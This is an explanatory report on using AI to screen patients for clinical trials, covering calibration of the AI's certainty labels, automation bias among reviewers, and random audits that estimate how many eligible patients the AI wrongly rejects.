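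The better calibration also helped show when clinicians could stop reviewing. In a live review, nobody knows how many errors remain, so the team has to rely on an estimate. With the new method, the estimated error rate fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed about 56% of patients, when the true rate was 2.1%. The estimate was therefore cautious, so clinicians would review more patients than necessary to reach 5%. With the LLM's own ratings, the estimate did not fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients.

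I find this the most promising approach, but the evidence comes from one simulation. The method performed best in all 100 simulated groups, but each group was a sample of 100 from the same 136 patients, so these were not 100 independent tests. The study also did not compare the method with the LLM's confidence after recalibration on the same reviews. Recalibration might have narrowed the gap.

Oni and colleagues expect the method to work for eligibility criteria too. But a small trial might finish recruiting before the method has enough decisions to learn from. The method also copies the reviewers' habits, so if they wrongly reject patients with vague ECOG notes, it will become confident in the same mistake.

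### Local recalibration

Recalibration adjusts labels to match results at a particular site. In the simplest version, a hospital checks a sample of answers with each label and replaces the label with the share it found correct. If 90% of the "high" answers were correct, "high" becomes 0.90. Another version uses a formula to adjust all the scores at once.

Ibrahim and colleagues show how much adjusting a model's probabilities can improve its accuracy. The commercial model Jev was good at ranking eligible pairs above ineligible ones (AUROC 0.882). But at the standard cut-off of 0.5 it accepted only 23.7% of pairs, although 56.5% were eligible, and its accuracy was 63.9%. The team then used 2,233 other pairs to fit two numbers, one that made the probabilities more or less extreme and one that adjusted for how common eligible pairs were. This raised accuracy on the test pairs to 81.3%. Their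 own model, which already had a sensible cut-off, gained almost nothing. Higher accuracy at one cut-off does not prove that a label of 0.95 is right 95% of the time.

Checking a single label takes more cases than a hospital might expect. If 90% of the checked answers are correct, the uncertainty is:

| Answers checked | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
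| 800 | 720 | 88% to 92% |

Each certainty label needs its own check, ideally for each criterion and each answer ("met" or "not met"). With 20 criteria, three labels and two answers, 200 checks for each combination would total 24,000. Few hospitals could do that, so most will have to pool similar criteria, much as Oni and colleagues did with similar treatment changes.

The 2,233 pairs used for the adjustment also came from only 15 synthetic patients, and answers about the same patient provide less information than answers about different patients. In the test set of 50 synthetic patients, accuracy for individual patients ranged from below 45% to above 90%. The 6,975 test pairs gave a confidence interval about as wide as 820 independent pairs would have given. By the same ratio, the 2,233 pairs were equivalent to about 260 independent pairs.

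The adjustment can stop working at a new hospital even if the AI performs as before, because positive predictive value falls where eligible patients are rarer. Suppose the AI labels 81% of eligible patients and 9% of ineligible patients "confident match". If half of all patients are eligible, 90% of those labels are correct, but if only 10% are eligible, 50% are correct.

The certainty labels can also be less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a method based on repeated answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 on familiar kinds of data and 0.31 on unfamiliar kinds. Calibration training reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18, which is still a large difference. A new trial may have criteria unlike those in the sample, or define a familiar term such as "line of therapy" differently.

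Changing the model is just as risky. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the same A-or-B design on several base models. One version accepted 61.8% of the test pairs and another 45.7%, so an adjustment suited to the first would have made the second worse. Even an unchanged commercial service can give slightly different results for the same pair. The team accidentally sent 2,638 pairs to Jev twice, and it returned a different rounded probability for 1,384 of them, though only 23 crossed the cut-off. A hospital should repeat its check whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the trial, and have people review the affected cases until it has the results.

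### Words instead of numbers

Many systems report certainty in words, and readers attach very different numbers to the same word. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, a group of officials agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

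The same could happen with "likely eligible". If one coordinator reads it as 60% and another as 90%, their readings fall on opposite sides of an upper limit of 0.80, and only the first will send the patient for review. "Possible match" is worse, because it could describe a patient with a complete record who barely fits the trial or one who fits well but has a missing test result. Numbers can also mislead if the screen does not show whether 0.9 is the patient's chance of being eligible or the AI's certainty that she is not.

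A hospital can avoid much of this by showing the result of its own checks next to the label, for example "correct in 24 of the last 40 ECOG answers".

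## Do reviewers catch errors in the matches the AI is confident about?

Reviewers catch some of these errors, but often fewer than they would by reading the record without AI. AI help usually makes people more accurate on average, but when the AI is wrong, it tends to pull them toward the wrong answer. Neither experience nor extra time fully prevents this.

### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result: commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong output without checking it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

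Suppose Mrs. Novak's oncologist has now recorded an ECOG score of 1, and the AI labels her a confident match. In one version, her biopsy was seven months ago, but the AI has mistaken the report's reprint date for the biopsy date and marked the six-month criterion as met. A coordinator who accepts that label makes a commission error. In another version, she had a second heart attack in the spring, but the only mention is in a letter the system did not retrieve. A coordinator who sees "not present" on the screen and looks no further makes an omission error.

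The wrong date takes seconds to find if the pathology report is on the screen. The missing heart attack is much harder to find because there is no passage to check, so the coordinator would have to search the whole record. Radiologists have had the same trouble with older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without help.

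### Why confident matches invite it

Errors among confident matches should be rare. In the MSK-MATCH test, the AI was wrong in at most about 2.3% of the cases it closed alone. If confident matches had the same error rate, a coordinator who approved all of them unread would be right almost 98% of the time, and a batch of 50 would have a 31% chance of containing no errors.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Psychologists have shown this "prevalence effect" in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reading a medical record is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ. But the effect is a reason to expect that studies with many planted errors make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be in routine work.

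Lack of time adds to the problem. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time an expert who had been right alone followed it to a wrong answer. The time limit did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger because hurried experts moved closer to the AI's number.

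The certainty label may make people slightly less vigilant still. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who felt more confident while using an AI also relied on it more.

### A randomised test in cancer trial prescreening

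Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, and colleagues published a randomised study of AI-assisted prescreening in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. A copy of its registry record at Syfrah (2024) describes the design. The study used 355 charts from community practices, all for patients with lung or colorectal cancer. Research coordinators extracted the facts needed to judge eligibility, working alone in one group of charts and with AI in another. In a third group, the AI worked alone. Two or three clinicians who did not know which group a chart was in set the correct answers, and an extracted answer counted as correct only if it matched theirs exactly.

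In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, lead author Parikh reports that coordinators were 76% accurate with AI and 71% without it, or roughly one more correct fact in every 20. The gain was larger for biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that help determine which drugs suit it, with accuracy rising from 81% to 91%. The AI alone was less accurate than the human reviewers, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, so reviewers working with AI were the most accurate of the three.

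Coordinators took about 37 minutes per chart with or without the AI. Parikh thinks those using the AI spent less of that time finding information and more of it checking the AI's work, which he suggests may help prevent over-reliance.

On facts where the AI was badly wrong, coordinators who used it did worse than those who worked without it, which Parikh attributes to automation bias. AI help lowered accuracy on ECOG status, for example. That result is plausible, because a coordinator who already sees a score on the screen has less reason to look for remarks about daily life that might contradict it. On other facts, the AI was right but coordinators doubted it, and together they did worse than the AI alone.

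These results are the closest available to a coordinator verifying matches, and they support giving coordinators AI help. But the study scored individual facts rather than decisions about patients, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's confident but wrong matches a coordinator would catch. Mendel.ai, whose database supplied the charts, funded the study. Winship says the company had no role in the design or analysis.

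### What happens when the advice is deliberately wrong

Researchers can measure how often people catch errors by planting some. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

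Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower. The training did not make the doctors immune to flawed advice, but the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap could come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

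The best-known earlier experiment, from 2023, has the same limitation and a far larger effect. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

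A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows the results of both experiments by reader experience.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans with a false AI finding rated as normal: without AI → with AI |
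|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both, but even the most experienced mammogram readers lost 37 points. The experts in the aneurysm study appeared unaffected, but this could be luck, as there were only 30 readings per cell. Experience also helped in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, where the odds of following wrong advice were about one-eleventh as high for advanced trainees as for junior ones. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts were less susceptible to wrong advice. It adds that people can partly tell right recommendations from wrong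 ones, since they agree with the wrong ones less often.

The largest of these experiments also has the most useful baseline. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, their treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions.

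Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points, and physicians lost 10. This comparison was exploratory, but it matters for trial screening because a coordinator usually verifies the match and may have less medical training than either group.

Coordinators can check some of the AI's answers against a record, such as a bilirubin value against the laboratory report, unlike a radiologist, who can't look up the right BI-RADS rating. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to verify. Coordinators should therefore be best at catching errors in blood values and dates, and worst with ECOG scores and events that the AI says never happened.

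### Distrust of correct answers

Reviewers can also make a good match worse by overruling it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. They kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, specialists examining the gullet for early cancer disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced specialists were more reluctant to trust the AI. The reviewers who are best at resisting the AI's errors may therefore also be the most likely to overrule its correct answers.

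When almost all the matches are right, a reviewer can do more harm by overturning a few correct ones than she prevents by catching errors. Suppose 23 of 1,000 confident matches are wrong. With the same illustrative costs as before (5 units for a false match and 50 for a false rejection), a good reviewer who catches 18 of the 23 errors lowers the total by 90 units. If she also wrongly overturns 2 of the 977 correct matches, she adds 100 units, and the hospital would have done better without the check.

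The result depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted, and a false match might count for much more in a trial of a dangerous drug. But the result suggests that, during verification, a reviewer should overturn a confident match only when she can point to the passage that shows a failed criterion. If she has doubts but no such passage, the case should go for resolution.

### What should the reviewer see?

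A system can show its answer, its certainty, both, or only that it has declined to answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared several of these options by asking 198 members of the public whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI would have deferred to a person on all 80 photographs, and the team chose them so that the AI's predictions were right exactly half the time.

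| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The deferral message helped, perhaps because telling people that the photograph was difficult made them concentrate. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall, even though the prediction was right as often as it was wrong. It raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs that the AI had classified correctly but lowered it by 8.7 on the others. (These two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

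This imbalance arose because the same photographs were difficult for both people and the AI. Most participants already agreed with the AI's correct predictions, so seeing them changed few minds. Fewer already agreed with its wrong predictions, which left more people who could be misled. The same could happen with a vague clinic note that is hard for both the model and the coordinator to interpret.

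These participants were amateurs looking at photographs, and Bondi and colleagues did not expect the exact pattern to hold elsewhere. Jabbour and colleagues later found a less favourable result with clinicians. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Predictions for the patient's other conditions stayed visible.

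| On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden, with a deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the AI's wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the number of needed treatments that clinicians missed. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions for which the AI gave a number. The problem mainly affected clinicians who had never used such a tool at work. The share of needed treatments they missed was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for those who had used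 one, although the experienced users also differed in age and profession.

An eligibility screen also has some criteria filled in and others left open. If the entry for heart attacks is blank, a coordinator may assume the patient had none. "Not determined: no cardiology records searched" would be harder to misread.

Showing a certainty score does not necessarily improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people were influenced more by the accuracy they had observed than by the AI's stated confidence. Reviewers should therefore see the system's local track record and be told which of the matches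 they approved later failed formal screening.

### Countermeasures and their cost

The table shows the estimated time that five countermeasures would add to a review of 100 confident matches. The baseline is about 1.2 hours for all 100, based on the 43 seconds per case that reviewers took in the MSK-MATCH test.

| Countermeasure | Added time per 100 matches | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own answer first, all criteria | 33 hours | A full manual review takes 20 minutes |
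| Recording one's own answer first, one criterion | 3.3 hours | Two minutes to find and judge one fact |
| Source passages | Almost none | Reviewers already read them in the 43 seconds |
| Five planted errors | 4 minutes, plus preparation | Same pace as other cases |
| A second reader | 1.2 hours | Same pace as the first |
| A two-minute minimum | 2.1 hours | Nobody takes longer than the minimum |

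Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's should protect against commission errors, because they have to look at the evidence before the AI can influence them, but findings are mixed. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested both orders with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources alone. These results give no reason to have the clinician answer first, though the trial measured overall accuracy, not how many AI errors the clinicians caught. The dermatologists, who also answered first, resisted most of the AI's wrong advice but also ignored most of its right advice.

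The order can influence the AI as well. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, compared with 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. This happened even though the AI was instructed to reason independently. An eligibility system should therefore finish its answer before it receives the coordinator's, so that any agreement between them doesn't come from the AI having seen the coordinator's answer.

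A full independent review also takes as much work as having no AI. A quicker version would hide the AI's answer on only one or two criteria where it often errs, such as ECOG status. This would also keep coordinators in practice at judging those criteria.

Showing reviewers the source passages requires the fewest resources of these measures and is probably the one to adopt first. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI partners and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The AI's confidence did not predict switching well. General explanations have a poorer record. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased AI advice.

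A passage helps only if reviewers act on what they read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which reports the experiment, recommends making the workload independent of the AI's suggestion. In an eligibility tool, approving a match should therefore take as many clicks as overturning one. Requiring a coordinator to type a reason only when she disagrees gives her an incentive to agree.

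Quoted passages also do little to reduce omission errors. For exclusion criteria, a ready-made keyword search of the documents the system did not retrieve would help more than a quotation.

**Planted errors.** Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays to keep screeners alert and measure how many of the weapons they find. A hospital could similarly add invented patients with incorrect matches to the cases its reviewers check. If 2.3% of confident matches are wrong, adding 5 planted errors to every 100 matches would raise the error rate among the matches reviewers see from 2.3% to 7%.

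More frequent errors may not be enough to change reviewers' behaviour. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists still followed most of them. Telling reviewers promptly what they missed seems essential, because the accuracy people observe affects them more than stated confidence does.

Planting errors in the form of invented patients may be more useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch than for keeping them alert, since a hospital otherwise doesn't know how many wrong matches its reviewers approve. A precise estimate takes time because it requires many planted errors. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The software must also remove the invented patients before anyone acts on them.

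A second coordinator could check each match, just as breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) followed this practice, with a discussion to reach consensus. If two coordinators each catch 60% of wrong matches, and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. But when both see the same wrong label, their misses will be related. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, the total is 72%.

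Showing the second coordinator the first one's verdict would make this worse. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether its stated source was an AI or a human. The second coordinator should see neither the AI's verdict nor the first coordinator's, which makes the reading slower than the table assumes. A hospital could make time for this with a sample of matches, or with trials in which a false match would be dangerous. The two coordinators should discuss disagreements, because letting either one reject a patient alone would increase false rejections.

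A minimum reading time would stop reviewers from approving a match without opening the record, and the results from Rosbach and colleagues suggest that less hurried reviewers would make smaller errors. But extra time does not reliably prevent automation bias. The doctors in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and Parikh's coordinators spent about 37 minutes on each chart.

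## What happens to confident errors that nobody reviews?

Reviewers can only catch errors in the cases they see. When the AI wrongly rejects a case without human review, the error usually stays hidden. A hospital can estimate how often this happens by rereading a random sample of rejections, but even if a few hundred contain no errors, the true error rate could still be higher than that result suggests.

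### Why false rejections stay hidden

Formal screening may catch a false match, but no later step catches a false rejection. Suppose the AI misreads the cardiologist's letter and dates Mrs. Novak's heart attack to this spring. It labels her ineligible with high certainty, and nobody calls her. She can't complain because she doesn't know the trial exists. The hospital sees only slow recruitment, which is normal.

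Breast screening is different because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later, so researchers can count the errors. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 past mammograms with at least a year of follow-up to simulate an AI that closed low-risk cases without a radiologist.

| Share closed by the AI | Mammograms closed | Cancers among them | Of these, caught by radiologists at the time |
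|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85,220 | 223 | 141 |
| 36% | 41,127 | 49 | 30 |

In the first row, only 0.26% of the closed mammograms came from women with cancer. But the whole set contained 864 cancers, so the AI would have closed about a quarter of the cancer cases. Automation would also have spared 5,803 women without cancer a recall. A trial team can't do the same calculation from follow-up data, because no later diagnosis would show that a patient who was never invited had been eligible.

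An AI can still miss abnormal cases when it is highly certain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested an AI on images of the digestive tract. When the test images were drawn at random from the same collection as the training images, the AI made no errors on the quarter of images where it was most certain. When the image resolution changed, it correctly identified 98.5% of the normal images in its most certain quarter, but only 61% of the abnormal ones.

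### How partial checking inflates sensitivity

If nobody reads the rejections, the accuracy figures also omit the false ones. If Syed and colleagues had checked only the matches, they would have missed the 2 false rejections and calculated the system's sensitivity as 100% instead of 82%.

Statisticians call this partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out unchecked patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. In *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy*, for example, Nouri, Bouhalassa and colleagues (2026) used a checklist of signs and symptoms to screen 200 patients for a form of spinal cord damage in the neck. Most patients who screened positive had an MRI scan to check the result, but few who screened negative did.

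| Checklist result | Patients | Scanned | Disease found | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 69 | 57 | 29 | 69 × 29/57 ≈ 35.1 |
| Negative | 131 | 26 | 1 | 131 × 1/26 ≈ 5.0 |

Among scanned patients, the checklist found 29 of 30 cases, a sensitivity of 96.7%. Weighting the checklist-positive and checklist-negative groups by their full sizes gives an estimated 35.1 of 40.1 cases found, or 87.4%. The corrected figure could plausibly range from 67% to 100%, because it depends on a single missed patient. It also assumes that the 26 scanned negatives, who had scans for other medical reasons, were typical of all 131.

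The same gap affects studies of trial matching. In most of the retrospective groups that Fang and colleagues used to test TrialGPT 2.0, clinicians labelled at most ten of its top-ranked trials per patient. Those labels measure how many recommendations were good, but not how many suitable trials the system ranked too low. At the National Cancer Institute, clinicians labelled all nine candidate trials for each of 100 patients, so that test could measure both. Even in breast screening, where registries make missed cancers easier to find, the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that only 7 of 13 studies had linked negative results to a cancer registry.

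### What a random audit can show

The remedy is for an expert to reread a random sample of the rejections. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a trial. The AI rejects 9,000 on its own, and staff find 100 eligible patients among the other 1,000. An expert then rereads 300 randomly chosen rejections and finds no mistakes.

If 1% of all the rejections were wrong, the chance of a clean audit would be

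0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For any audit that finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases reread.

Even with an error rate below 1%, the AI could have missed up to about 90 of the 9,000 patients, almost as many as the 100 the hospital found. The workflow's true sensitivity could therefore be as low as 53% (100 of 190). Ninety is an upper limit, not a best guess, but if the AI had missed 45 patients, an audit of this size would still find none of them about 22% of the time. If the expert had found one mistake, the upper limit would have risen to about 1.6%, or roughly 140 patients.

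A small audit can leave a wide range of plausible error rates. In the literature review *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, the authors reread 100 of the 339 papers an AI had excluded and found two that it should have kept. That is an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. At the top of that range, the AI would have wrongly excluded about 24 of the 339 papers.

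This arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every eligible patient. If the auditor recognised only 36% of them, as the Texas screener did, a clean audit of 300 would only show that the error rate is below about 2.8%, or 250 patients. Two auditors working separately would do better. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, individual doctors varied widely in how many suitable patients they found, but 18 of the 19 were recognised by at least one doctor. Auditors also shouldn't know that the AI rejected a case, since they may defer to it. The hospital can hide this by mixing the audited rejections into the queue of uncertain cases.

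### Larger and stratified audits

A larger audit lowers the upper limit on how many patients the AI could have missed, but it takes more time. The table continues the example of 9,000 rejections and 100 known eligible patients, assuming each record takes ten minutes to review.

| Rejections reread, no errors found | Hours | Missed patients still possible (95% confidence) | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
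|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | about 90 | 53% |
| 900 | 150 | about 28 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 500 | about 7 | 93% |

A stratified audit makes better use of the expert's time by sampling most heavily where errors are likely. Suppose the AI rejected 8,000 of the 9,000 patients on age or a recent blood value, which a database query can recheck, and the other 1,000 because of something it read in free text. If the expert rereads 300 of those 1,000 and finds no errors, at most about 8 eligible patients remain in that group. This works only if the query is reliable for the other 8,000, because even if the expert reread 50 of them by hand and found no errors, about 470 eligible patients could still have been missed.

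Confident errors can cluster in one kind of case, which is another reason to stratify the sample. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) covered 546 hospital admissions and examined the four in which a diagnostic system kept a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of at least 0.70. All four involved the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts, and in each a single imaging report had raised the system's confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7. In trial screening, long criteria are an obvious group to sample heavily, because models and reviewers disagree more about them.

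The hospital must then weight each group's result by the group's size, or the audit's overall result will be misleading. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to exclude patients with signs of dementia or other brain disease from a study of normal brains. The LLM searched 210,761 clinical summaries in two steps, and a doctor reread 100 of them.

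| LLM result | Summaries | Reread | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative at the first step | 192,829 | 25 | 2 |
| Negative at the second step | 10,895 | 25 | 0 |
| Positive | 7,037 | 50 | 7 |

The study reports a sensitivity of 96%, because the LLM flagged 43 of the 45 relevant summaries in the audit. But the 25 summaries in the top row represent almost 193,000. Weighted to account for this, the results imply that the LLM would have found about 6,050 relevant summaries and missed about 15,400, a sensitivity of 28%. This estimate depends on only two errors in 25 summaries, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 76%. The LLM probably did much better at identifying patients, since each scan had about 42 summaries and one positive was enough to exclude the patient.

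A hospital can also test sensitivity directly by running the AI on patients who joined the trial by another route, such as a doctor's referral. If the AI matches all of 50 such patients, its sensitivity for this group is probably above 94%. This takes far less reading than a random audit, but referred patients may have tidier records than the patients the AI misses.

### Who is likeliest to be missed

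Patients treated at several hospitals are clearly at risk of being wrongly excluded, because the evidence that they qualify may be in a record the system can't read. In the study by Vishwanathan and colleagues, 1,492 of the 6,516 scans that passed an earlier check had no clinical data in the hospital's database, and 1,431 of those came from other hospitals. None of the 1,492 reached the final group. That does no harm to patients in a study of normal brains, but in trial screening the same filter would deprive them of a chance to take part.

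Whether such patients get a confident rejection or a review depends largely on the system's rule for missing information. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model whose uncertainty was 42% higher when a patient's imaging was missing. The model placed 35.7% of patients from rural and primary care facilities in the most uncertain quarter of cases, compared with 13.1% of patients from large specialist hospitals. The paper treats this as a strength because it directs attention to the patients about whom the model has the least information. I think that is right if a reviewer has the time and access to find the missing records, but otherwise those patients only wait longer.

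Patients with unusual histories are a harder problem because there are few similar cases to test on. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) studied rare findings on chest X-rays and found that methods that improved average results could still leave the worst-off subgroup with many missed findings.

There is little direct evidence from trial screening. Only 14% of the 121 studies that Yin and colleagues reviewed addressed bias, and Ghosh and colleagues note a lack of bias analyses in patient-trial matching. AI could also make access fairer. Morrison and colleagues point out that minorities, older people and rural patients are already underrepresented in cancer trials, and that screening every patient for many trials might help. An AI that misses some rural patients may still find more of them than a coordinator who doesn't have time to open their records.

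Checking results by age, sex and ethnicity is necessary but may not be enough. According to *Generalization*, the patients for whom a model is unreliable may not fall into these groups. An audit should therefore also check results by features of the patient record, such as the number of hospitals involved and whether key documents are missing.

### Can abstaining widen the gaps?

Letting a model decline uncertain cases usually raises its average accuracy, but some groups may benefit much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Each dataset contained a misleading clue. In the X-ray set, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in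 patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

The team gradually raised how certain a model had to be before it answered, and measured accuracy separately for each group. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In one dataset, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. For the X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some cut-offs and fell at others. For photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model answered fewer cases.

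Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy because it removes right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right about 45 of 100 patients in a group and wrong about 55. If it declines the 60 cases where it is least certain, 30 right and 30 wrong, then 15 right answers and 25 wrong ones remain, and its accuracy drops from 45% to 37.5%. Jones and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how certainty is distributed, this always happens in groups where a model is right less than half the time. Training the models to do well on their worst group largely solved the problem, but required knowing which group each training case belonged to.

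Later work has found the same risk but no fix that works in every case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) both warn that abstaining can disadvantage small or underrepresented groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared ways of measuring certainty in three image models, each set to answer about 80% of cases. On bird photographs, the share of cases answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share with one common measure, but only 4 to 6 points below with another. On a second dataset, however, switching to the apparently fairer measure raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points.

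Another option is to set a separate cut-off for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses separate cut-offs to keep every group's error rate within a limit, but this means fewer answers for the harder groups. That may be acceptable in trial screening, where a person reviews any patient who doesn't get an automatic answer. None of these studies tested eligibility decisions, so a hospital has to measure the gaps in its own system, just as it has to check calibration by subgroup.

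### When to check again

An audit that finds no problems covers only the trial, model and kind of records it sampled. A change in any of these should prompt a new audit. Wójcik and colleagues list model drift and weak local validation among the recurring risks of using AI in trials.

A model that screens accurately for one trial may not do so for a new one. In the ChatGPT study, an older model screened 124 cases for several breast cancer trials. Its specificity stayed between 83% and 96%, but its sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100% across trials. There were only 19 suitable patients, so the extremes are partly due to chance. Amending a protocol can also make old rejections wrong. If Mrs. Novak's trial raised its bilirubin limit from 1.2 to 1.5 mg/dL, the hospital should reconsider everyone it had rejected for a value in between. It can find these patients with a simple search if the system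 stores the reason for each rejection.

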